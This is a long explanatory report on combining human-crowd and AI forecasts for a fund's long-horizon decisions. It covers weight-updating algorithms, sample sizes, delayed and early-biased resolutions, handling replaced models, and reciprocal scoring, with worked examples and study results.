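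After each question, the fund multiplies each forecaster's weight by e^(−2 × its Brier score on that question). On the same three questions, the AI's weight goes from 0.2 to 0.23, then 0.28, then 0.15. The miss lowers the weight less than it does under the log score because the Brier score of a single forecast can't exceed 1.

The algorithm then combines the forecasts in a slightly unusual way. With the humans at h, the AI at a and an AI weight of w, it calculates

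Y = (1 − w)e^(−2(1 − h)²) + we^(−2(1 − a)²)

N = (1 − w)e^(−2h²) + we^(−2a²)

and forecasts ½ + ¼ ln(Y/N). On the trade agreement this gives 65.1%, almost the same as the plain average's 65%. The two methods differ more when the forecasters are further apart. With the humans at 99% and the AI at 1%, the algorithm gives 74% and the plain average gives 79%.

The blend's total Brier score can exceed a forecaster's total by at most half the natural logarithm of 1 over that forecaster's starting weight. If the humans start at 0.8 and the AI at 0.2, the blend's total can exceed the humans' by at most 0.112 and the AI's by at most 0.80, however many questions resolve. With the AI's weight fixed at 0.2, the blend's score can exceed the humans' by almost as much, 0.111, on a single question. Vovk and Zhdanov prove that no method can guarantee a smaller limit when all the forecasters start with equal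 weights.

If the fund uses plain averages instead, the known guarantee requires a learning rate of 0.5 and is four times looser, at 0.45 relative to the humans and 3.2 relative to the AI. In practice this may not matter. Vovk and Zhdanov tested several methods on bookmakers' odds, using eight bookmakers for 6,473 English football matches and four for 10,087 tennis matches. The table gives the most by which each method's total loss ever exceeded that of the best bookmaker at the time, on their scale:

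| Method | Football | Tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Vovk's algorithm | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| The same weights with plain averaging | 1.13 | 1.11 |
| Weights updated by log score | 1.06 | 4.65 |
| Equal weights throughout | 2.54 | 3.79 |
| All the weight on the best bookmaker so far | 2.80 | 1.56 |
| Guaranteed limit for Vovk's algorithm | 2.08 | 1.39 |

Plain averaging with the learned weights did slightly better than Vovk's algorithm on both sports. Weights updated by log score did best on football but worst on tennis, so updating on the score the fund cares about is safer.

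But even the larger numbers are tiny. Spread over all the tennis matches, 3.79 is less than 0.0004 per match. Most of the bookmakers were about equally good, so learning their weights could help only a little. An untested AI and a human crowd could differ much more in accuracy.

### Losing the benefit of the blend

These rules compare the humans with the AI and eventually give nearly all the weight to the better one. That is a mistake if a blend of the two beats both, as it did in the 2024 study by Halawi's team. If that study's AI system had started with a weight of 0.2 under Vovk's rule and trailed the crowd by its average of 0.030 per question, its weight would have fallen below 0.001 after 100 questions, and the blend would have lost its advantage.

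The fund can solve this by treating the blend as a forecaster in its own right. It would run the update on two candidates, the humans alone and a fixed blend with an AI weight of 0.2, giving them starting weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The blend beat the crowd by 0.003 per question. Over the study's 914 questions, that multiplies the odds in its favour by about 240 and raises the blend's weight from 0.2 to 0.98. If the blend had done worse than the humans, the fund would have lost less than 0.112 in total by including it.

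The fund could also use more candidates, keeping 0.8 on the humans and giving 0.02 to each of ten blends with AI weights from 0.1 to 1. The limit relative to the humans stays the same, and the fund's total can exceed the best blend's by at most 1.96. But the candidates' scores will be very close together, so the fund will need many questions to tell them apart.

### How many questions it takes to tell who is better

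The spring 2026 comparison between bots and Pros on Metaculus gives a sense of the numbers. The bot team's score of −1.25 over 99 questions had a margin of error of 3.62 either way. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. To bring it down to 1.25, the size of the observed gap, Metaculus would need

99 × (3.62 ÷ 1.25)² ≈ 830

independent questions, or about 810 after a small correction for the larger sample. At 99 shared questions a season and three seasons a year, that takes nearly three years. A fund that resolves 30 questions a year would need 27.

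If the true gap is 1.25, Metaculus would have only a 50% chance of a statistically significant result even with 800 questions, and would need about 1,650 for an 80% chance. The summer gap was only 0.26. If scores vary as much as they did in spring, measuring a gap that small would take roughly 19,000 questions.

Large gaps show up much sooner. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team scored −20.03 with a margin of 8.61 over 93 questions. By the same calculation, 17 questions would have been enough to shrink the margin to the size of the gap. The fund can hope to detect a terrible AI within a year, but it will probably never learn from its own questions whether a good AI is slightly better or slightly worse than its crowd. It should therefore change its weights mainly in response to big failures.

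### Slower learning

The most direct way to make the weights less jumpy is to lower the learning rate. At a rate of 0.5, for example, the fund multiplies each weight by the square root of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. *From Many Models, One* (2025), a paper on economic forecasting, describes the two extremes. A rate of zero never changes the weights, and an infinite rate always puts everything on the forecaster with the best total so far. For the three questions in the first table, the AI's weight would be:

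| Learning rate | After question 1 | After question 2 | After question 3 | Limit on total log-score loss relative to the humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | None |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 2.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Infinite | 1 | 1 | 0 | None |

For rates up to 1, the limit is 0.223 divided by the rate, so slower learning weakens the protection against a bad AI. The argument for learning slowly anyway is that a rate of 1 overreacts to luck. Suppose the AI and the humans are equally good and typically differ by 20 points on questions near 50%. At that rate, each outcome shifts the logarithm of the ratio of their weights by about 0.4 in a random direction. After 100 questions, the shifts typically add up to about 4, enough to move the AI's weight from 0.2 to either 0.005 or 0.93 by luck alone.

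A learning rate that falls over time limits the effect of luck on the weights. One schedule in *From Many Models, One* makes the rate proportional to 1 divided by the square root of the number of questions so far. Total luck grows only with the square root of the number of questions, so the falling rate cancels its growth. A real difference in skill adds up in proportion to the number of questions, so it eventually outweighs luck. In the example, a schedule that starts at 0.83 would typically leave the AI's weight between 0.15 and 0.26 after 100 questions.

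A long losing run can also reduce the AI's weight almost to zero, and the AI then needs a similarly long winning run to recover. This is a problem if the developer replaces the AI with a better model. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for MTS with Bandit Access to Multiple Predictors* (2025) describes a variant called Share, which gives every forecaster back a small fraction of the total weight lost on each question. Using a fraction of 1% on the third question would have left the AI with a weight of 0.10 instead of 0.07. But with Share, the limit on the total loss relative to the humans grows with the number of questions.

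### Shrinking towards the starting weight

The fund can also estimate the best weight directly, by the regression of the humans' misses on the AI's disagreements with them. With few questions the estimate is very noisy, so the fund should move only part of the way towards it:

**w = (n × fitted weight + k × starting weight) ÷ (n + k)**

Here n is the number of resolved questions and k is the number of questions that the starting weight is worth. The best k depends on how far the true best weight is likely to be from the starting one. If that typical distance is τ and the humans' Brier score is H, then

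k = H ÷ (Dτ²)

With H = 0.15, D = 0.04 and a starting weight that is typically off by 0.2, k is about 94. If the fund started at 0.19 and a regression on its first 30 questions gives 0.50, it should raise the weight to about 0.27. If it expects the starting weight to be off by only 0.1, k rises to 375 and it should raise the weight only to 0.21.

Evidence from economics supports this caution. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) used professional forecasts of US economic growth to test a method that keeps weights close to prior ones. Its error was 6.6% lower than that of a simple average, while a standard method of fitting weights to past data had an error 72% higher. The gain over the simple average was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.080), so the study is stronger evidence against the standard method than for the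 cautious one. The study also weighted many forecasters, and fitting a single weight for the AI is much less likely to produce such large errors.

### Separate weights for separate topics

The AI may deserve a high weight on company earnings and a low one on treaties. If the fund fits a separate weight for each topic, it divides an already small sample, but if it uses one weight for everything, it ignores differences between topics. Partial pooling is a compromise that applies the formula above to each topic, with the weight for all topics together in place of the starting weight. The more questions resolve in a topic, the further its weight can move from the overall weight.

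The Metaculus results illustrate how this works with scores instead of weights. The bot team lost to the Pros on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions but beat them on numeric ones. Suppose that scores vary equally within each type and that the true scores for different types typically differ from the overall score by about 3 points. Each type's own result then counts for n/(n + 37) of its estimate, and the overall score of −1.25 supplies the rest:

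| Question type | Shared questions | Bot team's score | After partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 63 | −2.51 | −2.0 |
| Multiple choice | 9 | −5.02 | −2.0 |
| Numeric | 21 | 3.47 | 0.5 |

After pooling, the multiple-choice and yes-or-no results are the same. Before pooling, the multiple-choice result looks twice as bad, but it is based on only nine questions. Metaculus advises readers not to trust these breakdowns much.

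Some evidence suggests that the gains from learned weights depend on the topic. When Peng and colleagues combined pairs of language models, learned weights worked especially well on finance questions. The best single models on those questions had Brier scores between 0.21 and 0.25, barely better than answering 50% every time, compared with 0.08 to 0.11 in politics. The researchers think the weak finance forecasts may have left more room for improvement. They also warn that the two categories involved different models and questions.

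*TimeSeek* (2026), a study of AI agents forecasting prediction markets, suggests that future work try weights that depend on how much time is left and how uncertain the market is. It notes that larger samples would make such weights more stable. A fund with 30 resolved questions should probably use one overall weight, unless it has a strong reason, before seeing the results, to treat some topics differently.

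### Questions that share an outcome

The updating rule treats every question as independent evidence, which is often wrong. Suppose the fund records forecasts of whether the trade agreement will survive on five dates. Each time, the humans put the chance at 80% and the AI puts it at 5%, and the agreement survives. If the fund counts the five forecasts separately, the AI's weight falls from 0.2 to about one in four million. But all five forecasts concern the same outcome, and a single update would have left the AI with a weight of 0.015.

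The fund can fix this by averaging each forecaster's log scores over the five dates and updating once with the average. It should do the same for different questions that all depend on one event, such as who wins an election.

When questions in a group are related but not identical, a standard formula gives the number of independent questions they are worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

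where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. The 1,610 market questions that Alur and colleagues used came in groups of five. If the correlation was 0.5, they were worth about 540 independent questions, and if it was 0.8, about 380. The 800 questions in the Metaculus calculation would likewise become 2,400 if they came in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5.

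The limits on total loss hold no matter how correlated the questions are, because the proof uses only arithmetic. But correlation makes the fund far too confident about which forecaster is better.

### Learned weights in tests with language models

Peng and colleagues ran the largest test of learned weights. Learning the weights raised the share of pairs that matched the best model from 6% to 28%, and the share that beat both members from 66% to 96%. But when they averaged log-odds instead of probabilities, the share that matched the best model rose only from 4.6% to 7.5%.

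Several features of the test probably favoured the learned weights. The weights for each pair were fitted using roughly 500 to 1,500 resolved items. The researchers split these at random rather than by date, so closely related items could fall on both sides of the split. The weights didn't have to sum to 1. Weights of 0.4 and 0.4, for instance, put every blended forecast a fifth below the simple average, which helps if both models overestimate how often things happen. But the researchers report that correcting each model separately could not generally explain the gains.

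Douven came closer to real use by fitting weights for 15 models on 160 earlier questions and testing them on 94 later ones. The learned combination's average Brier score was 23% lower than the simple average's, but it was more accurate on only 46 of the 94 questions, so the gain came from large wins on a minority of questions. Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, which would be hard for a fund to justify.

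Some of Douven's gain could have come from moving forecasts towards 50%, but probably not all of it. Moving every forecast towards 50% can't change how the statements rank, yet the chance that the combination ranked a true statement above a false one rose from 50% with equal weights to 63% with learned weights.

Learning from the wrong questions can be worse than not learning at all. Alur and colleagues tested this with their extremizing factor, which they could either fix in advance or fit to data:

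| Extremizing factor | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No extremizing | 0.1140 |
| Fixed at √3 | 0.1076 |
| Fitted on other questions from the same benchmark | 0.1071 |
| Fitted on questions from the 2024 study by Halawi's team | 0.1104 |

Fitting the factor on similar questions gained almost nothing over the fixed value, and fitting it on a different set lost nearly half the benefit. The fund would face the same problem if it fitted the AI's weight on quarterly questions and applied it to ten-year ones.

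None of these studies updated a human–AI weight one question at a time, but the results of Tao and colleagues, whose four models failed to improve on the market, suggest how much updating might have helped. Blends with fixed AI weights of 0.2 and 0.5 scored 0.179 and 0.189, against the market's 0.176. Over the 144 questions, their total scores were therefore about 0.4 and 1.9 worse than the market's. If the questions had resolved one after another, the totals for Vovk's algorithm with the same starting weights would have been at most 0.11 and 0.35 worse than the market's.

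## Long waits, early resolutions and replaced models

The guarantee behind the updating rule assumes that each result arrives before the next forecast. Suppose the pension fund makes 50 ten-year forecasts this year. No results arrive until it has made them all, so the AI's weight stays at 0.2 throughout. Each blend's log score can be worse than the humans' by up to 0.223, so the total gap can reach 50 × 0.223, or about 11. If each result had arrived before the next forecast, the total gap could have been at most 0.223.

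### Learning from late results

One remedy is to run several copies of the updating rule. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) describes a method that gives each new forecast to a copy that isn't waiting for a result, and starts a new copy when all of them are waiting. The fund would need 50 copies. Each copy's loss can exceed the humans' by at most 0.223, so the limit on the total excess is again about 11. For the first batch, this is no better than leaving the weight alone. But the copies will have learned from that batch before a second begins, so the limit stays at about 11 however many batches follow, while a fixed weight of 0.2 adds another 11 to the limit with each batch.

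A 2002 theorem by Weinberger and Ordentlich, which Joulani and colleagues build on, shows that no method can improve on this approach in the worst case when every result arrives after the same known delay. That worst case occurs when the world changes only once per batch. For the fund, that would mean 50 questions that all depend on one thing, such as whether world trade splits into rival blocs, so it would in effect make the same bet 50 times before seeing the result.

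Delay does much less harm if the questions are independent and the AI's skill is stable. It then adds a fixed amount to the total loss instead of multiplying it, roughly the extra loss from using the wrong weight while the fund waits. In the bad case from the cold-start example, a weight of 0.19 made the blend's Brier score about 0.0033 worse than the crowd's on each question, or 0.17 over 50 questions.

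Separate copies waste evidence, because each learns from only one result in 50. Korotin, V'yugin and Burnaev (2019), in *Adaptive Hedging under Delayed Feedback*, keep a single set of weights and update it with whatever has arrived. For scores between 0 and 1, such as the Brier score, their limit on the total excess over the humans is

ln(1/0.8) ÷ η + η × (T/8 + S/4)

where η is the learning rate and T is the number of questions. S is the total delay: for each forecast, count how many more the fund makes before the result arrives, then add up the counts. For the fund's batch, S is 49 + 48 + … + 0 = 1,225. The lowest limit the formula then allows is 16.7, at a learning rate of 0.027. As a guarantee this is useless, because a blend with its weight fixed at 0.2 can't trail the humans by more than 50 × 0.11 = 5.6. The formula is more helpful about the learning rate. Without delay the best rate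 would be 0.19, so a fund that expects its results in large, late batches should react to each one much less.

Spreading the deadlines makes more sense than shrinking the AI's weight until the total exposure is tolerable. Limiting the log-score excess to 2 over 50 outstanding forecasts requires an AI weight of 0.04, which nearly removes the AI. With some questions due in one, two, three and five years, results start to arrive while most of the long forecasts are still open. If the fund has stored the human and AI forecasts separately, it can then update the weight and recalculate every open blend. Updating helps with decisions the fund hasn't yet made, but not with an investment it has already bought.

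### Early answers are mostly yes

Delay is more of a problem because the first results to arrive are not typical of the rest. A question like "will X happen by 2036?" can usually resolve early only if X happens, and otherwise stays open until the deadline.

Suppose the fund has 100 such questions, each with a true chance of 30%. The humans correctly forecast 30% every time, and the AI forecasts 60%. Within two years, six of the events have happened. Each yes doubles the AI's weight relative to the humans', so the six together raise the odds in its favour from 1:4 to 16:1 and its weight from 0.2 to 0.94. On new questions of the same kind, the fund's blend would be 58%, and its expected Brier score would be 0.08 worse than the humans'.

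An AI that answered 99% to everything would have done even better, with a weight of 0.997. Fitting the weight by regression doesn't help either, because on those six questions the formula gives a best AI weight of 2.3, which the fund would cap at 1.

Eventually about 30 of the 100 events happen and 70 don't. The AI's weight falls to roughly one in 400 million, but by then the fund may have relied on the AI for eight years.

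Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, demonstrated the problem with a simulated forecaster who gave the exact probability of each of 100,000 events. Whenever Lehmann checked the results before the last deadline had passed, these probabilities appeared too low. He then looked for the bias in 435,259 real forecasts on 2,018 Metaculus questions. Only 35 had resolved before a deadline that was still in the future, including whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 raised the frequency of "yes" for given forecasts by 1.47 percentage points (p < 0.01). Metaculus corrects for this bias in its public track record, but a fund that keeps its own scores has to correct for it itself.

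The bias rewards a mistake that forecasters already tend to make. In data from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and PredictionBook, the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that people overestimated the chance of a "yes", and that this overestimate seemed to grow with the time to resolution. If an AI has picked up the same habit, the early results will make its overestimates look accurate.

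The direction depends on the wording. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, which could resolve before 2026 only as "no". The fund's question is of this type, since it can resolve before the ten years are up only if the trade agreement lapses. If the agreement lapsed in the second year, the AI's 5% would look much better than the crowd's 80%, and the AI's weight would rise from 0.2 to 0.54. Among many such questions, the first to resolve would all favour whichever forecaster gave the lower probability.

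### Waiting, or scoring each year

The simplest remedy is to ignore a result until the question's original deadline has passed. Lehmann shows that this removes the bias. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* similarly recommends that backtests use only questions for which every possible answer could be verified by the time of scoring. But a fund that waits for the deadline on ten-year questions learns nothing from them for ten years.

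A better remedy, if the fund plans ahead, is to ask both forecasters at the start for the chance of the event in each year. It can then score every question every year, including those where nothing has happened. Suppose the humans and the AI in the example both spread the risk evenly over time. The humans' 30% over ten years implies a 6.9% chance in the first two, and the AI's 60% implies 16.7%. The six events still count in the AI's favour, but the 94 quiet questions now count against it:

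| What the fund scores | Results counted | AI weight |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved questions only, after two years | 6 yes | 0.94 |
| The first two years of all 100 questions | 6 yes, 94 not yet | 0.001 |
| All 100 questions, after ten years | 30 yes, 70 no | One in 400 million |

Scoring each year also means that evidence starts to arrive after twelve months. For the trade agreement, with the risk again spread evenly, the AI's weight would fall from 0.20 to 0.16 after one year of survival, 0.10 after three and 0.06 after five. A lapse in the first year would raise it to 0.75, compared with 0.54 if only the ten-year forecast were scored, but the AI's pessimistic forecast now lowers its weight in every year that the agreement survives.

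The earlier warning about scoring one outcome several times doesn't apply here. Each year's forecast is the chance that the event happens that year, given that it hasn't happened already, so the yearly log scores add up exactly to the log score for the date of the event. After ten years without the event, the AI's weight is 0.015, the same as if the fund had scored the question once at the end.

If the fund has only the ten-year probability, it can assume a constant yearly risk, as Lehmann suggests for 30-year earthquake forecasts that the US Geological Survey published in 2008. This can be unfair to an AI that expects the agreement to collapse at a renewal in year eight, because the AI would lose weight in each of the first seven years for a prediction it never made. The fund can avoid this by asking for a probability for each year at the start. This takes almost no extra effort with an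 AI, though human forecasters may find giving ten numbers per question tedious.

Even so, results from the early years test only the early part of a forecast, and two forecasters who agree about the next three years can still disagree widely about the following seven.

### Records that outlive the model

By the time a ten-year record is complete, the AI that made the forecasts will probably have long since been replaced. Even one-year records have this problem. In an interview transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch chief executive Dan Schwarz said that his company published AI stock rankings in August 2025 and that the resulting portfolio looked extremely good ten months later. But he said this showed only how good the company's method had been ten months earlier, which few people still cared about. He argued that people change less in a year, so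 last year's best human forecaster is probably still good.

Schwarz's company mostly relies on backtests instead, which let it rate a new model within 24 hours. The leakage problems described earlier make backtests a poor way to rate models on ten-year questions.

Under the updating rule, a better model can also inherit the near-zero weight left by its predecessor's poor forecasts. If that weight is one in a million and the new model gives each question's actual outcome 1.29 times the probability the humans gave it, the weight will take about 50 questions to return to 0.2.

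The fixed-share rule, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1995, prevents this in much the same way as the Share variant mentioned earlier. After each ordinary update, the fund moves every weight a small fraction α of the way back to where it started:

**new weight = (1 − α) × updated weight + α × starting weight**

With α at 0.05 and starting weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the humans' weight cannot fall below 0.04 or the AI's below 0.01. The improved model's weight would then return to 0.2 after about eight questions. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) points out that the two simpler methods are the extremes of this one, with an α of 0 giving ordinary updating and an α of 1 giving fixed weights.

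Fixed share also has a harder target than ordinary updating, which is designed to score about as well as whichever forecaster is best overall. *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) describes the target as the score of someone who splits the questions into periods and picks the best forecaster for each. Suppose the old model's total log score is 20 worse than the humans' over 50 questions, and the new model's is 20 better over the next 50. Ordinary updating would finish level with the humans, because the AI's loss and gain cancel out. Fixed share with α at 0.05 would finish at least 12.7 ahead of them.

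As with Share, the guarantee is weaker when nothing changes. If the humans are better throughout, the limit on the total excess grows by about 0.01 with each further question, reaching 1.2 after 100. A smaller α reduces this growth but also slows the recovery.

### How much a new version should inherit

Fixed share is designed for changes that come without warning, but the fund will usually know when its AI has been replaced. It can therefore keep a very small α for ordinary questions, in case the developer changes something without announcing it, and use a large α on the day of a replacement. The fund still has to decide how large that second α should be.

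Suppose the best weights for successive versions of an AI have a correlation of ρ, and the versions are otherwise equally likely to be good. The fund should then let the new version keep a fraction ρ of the difference between the old version's earned weight and the starting weight. In the earlier example of cautious learning, 30 resolved questions raised the AI's weight from 0.19 to 0.27. If ρ is 0.5, its successor would start at 0.23. This is the fixed-share formula with α = 1 − ρ.

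The fund will have to guess ρ at first, but running both versions on the same open questions can inform that guess. Separate runs of the AIA Forecaster typically differed by about 10 percentage points. If the new version's forecasts differ from the old version's by no more than the old version's differ between runs, it is effectively the same forecaster and should inherit nearly all of the old record. If the two versions often disagree by 30 points, the old record is little evidence of how well the new one will forecast. The fund should make the same comparison when it changes the search tool or prompt, since either can matter as much as a change of model.

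Assuming that all versions are equally likely to be good probably underrates new ones. The Metaculus bot team nearly caught up with the Pros between 2025 and 2026, so a fund that passed the 2025 record on to the 2026 bots would have given them far too little weight. When AI forecasters as a group are improving, the fund has more reason to reset a new model to the starting weight if its predecessor was bad than if it was good. The fund should also raise the starting weight if newer systems keep doing better on short questions.

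Another option is to keep a track record for a method of choosing AIs. The fund could always use the median of the five systems that did best on last season's short questions. The systems would change, but the method could build up a record over ten years. The Metaculus series is already such a record, because the bot team is picked afresh each season. The human forecast is similar, since few people in today's crowd will still be in it in 2036.

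### Interim questions

Waiting causes all of these problems, so signals that arrive sooner could help. *Delayed Bandits* (Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner who chooses repeatedly among options and sees an early signal long before the final result. The signals reduce the harm from waiting if their link to the result is stable and there are fewer possible signals than steps of delay. They don't help if the link can change arbitrarily. *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (2020) illustrates a stable link with book recommendations. It assumes that even if a book's popularity changes, someone who downloads it is just as likely to read it as before. The fund needs a similarly stable link between doing well on the early signal and being right after ten years.

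The most natural signals are intermediate questions, such as whether any party to the trade agreement will give formal notice of withdrawal by the end of 2028. Suppose the crowd gives this a 5% chance and the AI gives it 40%. If nobody gives notice, the ordinary update lowers the AI's weight from 0.2 to 0.14, and if somebody does, it raises it to 0.67.

Early questions about unlikely events or slow-moving things also favour forecasters who expect little to happen. In the Forecasting Research Institute's existential risk tournament, where early accuracy couldn't settle whose views on 2100 to prefer, many questions were of this kind, and the unlikely events didn't happen. This is partly why individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

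Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, shares this worry. He argues that "Things will change more slowly than you think" is a good habit for short-term forecasting but may be a bad one over a decade. The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030 and should show whether accuracy over a few years carries over to medium-term questions.

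Interim questions can also favour agreement with the crowd. An AI that copies the crowd on all of them keeps its weight whatever happens, while one that disagrees can lose weight through bad luck. If people in the crowd write the questions, they will tend to ask about routes to failure they have already thought of. The fund should therefore let both the AI and the crowd propose some of the questions, and favour those on which they disagree.

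### Later forecasts as provisional results

The fund could instead treat the crowd's later forecast as a stand-in for the outcome. Suppose that after three years the crowd has moved from 80% to 60%. If the fund puts 0.6 in place of the outcome in the regression formula for the best weight, it gets

(0.6 − 0.8) × (0.05 − 0.8) ÷ (0.05 − 0.8)² = 0.27

which is simply the fraction of the distance to the AI's forecast that the crowd has covered. If the crowd's later forecasts are calibrated and use everything the earlier ones did, this gives the right answer on average over many questions.

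Later forecasts tend to be more accurate over short periods, as the newer market prices on ForecastBench were. That doesn't show that a crowd will correct its mistakes about the 2030s by 2029.

If the crowd were slow to change its forecast, the AI's provisional weight would be too low, because the AI gets no credit for being right until the crowd agrees with it. Suppose the agreement's true chance of survival is 20%, but the crowd still says 80% three years later. The AI's provisional weight is then zero, although the best weight is 0.8.

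The opposite error occurs if people in the crowd read the AI's forecast. If 30% of them adopt its 5% and the rest stay at 80%, the crowd's mean falls to 57.5%, and the AI gets a provisional weight of 0.30 even though nobody has learned anything about the agreement. The fund can reduce both problems by taking the later forecast from a new panel that has seen neither original forecast, though that panel may still share the first crowd's assumptions.

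Weather forecasters have tried a related idea. *Online Learning with Optimism and Delay* (2021) combines models that forecast some weeks ahead, and fills in missing results with "hints", or guesses based on the results so far. The combined forecasts performed robustly from year to year. But those results arrive within weeks and can expose a bad guess, whereas with a ten-year wait, a bad guess can do a lot of damage first. The fund should keep provisional results separate from real ones, so that it can remove each provisional result when its question resolves.

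### Reciprocal scoring

Another approach scores people on how well they predict each other's forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), the organisers divide strong forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Someone who expects the other group to work hard and be accurate does best by trying to work out the true answer. The score doesn't depend on the outcome, so the organisers can pay prizes straight away, even for questions that will never resolve.

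The method can also produce a bad answer. In the paper's example, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and they win a prize if their answers match. They could all research the question carefully and say 500 million, but they would also win if they all said zero. The careful answer becomes the only stable one if everybody knows that at least one participant always does the research, and believes that careful research leads everyone to the same number.

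To test the method, the researchers had 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid cases, less than a month ahead. They offered one group prizes for accuracy, a second group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third group prizes by lottery. In the table, lower is better:

| Group | People | Median score, central forecasts | Median score, full range of forecasts |
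|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes by lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On central forecasts, predicting the panel worked as well as predicting the outcome (p = 0.40). On the full range it worked slightly worse (p = 0.03), but still better than the lottery. This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder. However, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) argues that the experiment was much closer to proxy scoring, in which a trusted estimate replaces the outcome, than to reciprocal scoring. The questions also resolved within weeks. And because the experiment compared groups, it doesn't show that the people who best predicted the panel were also the most accurate, which the fund would need to know to set weights this way.

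The method discourages people from using information that others lack. Someone who has read an important article in a language few people know would do better to ignore it if the other group is unlikely to have seen it. Karger and colleagues propose large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Large teams help with facts that are hard to find, but not with a conclusion that only an unusual way of thinking would reach.

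The problem is worse for an AI, because language models learn from human writing and may be very good at guessing what a crowd will say. If the fund scored its AI by the squared distance from the human median, the average score would be the disagreement D, so the AI would get the most weight when its forecasts added the least to the human median.

There is also less reason to use reciprocal scoring on an AI, because the method is meant to give people an incentive. Schwarz advises against prediction markets for AIs because, he said, an AI does a task equally well whether or not money depends on it. The fund could still use reciprocal scoring to get more careful ten-year forecasts from its human panel, by having two groups of people predict each other's answers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend it as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores,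 and argue that it would be worthwhile even if the gains in knowledge were modest and reached only one to five years ahead.
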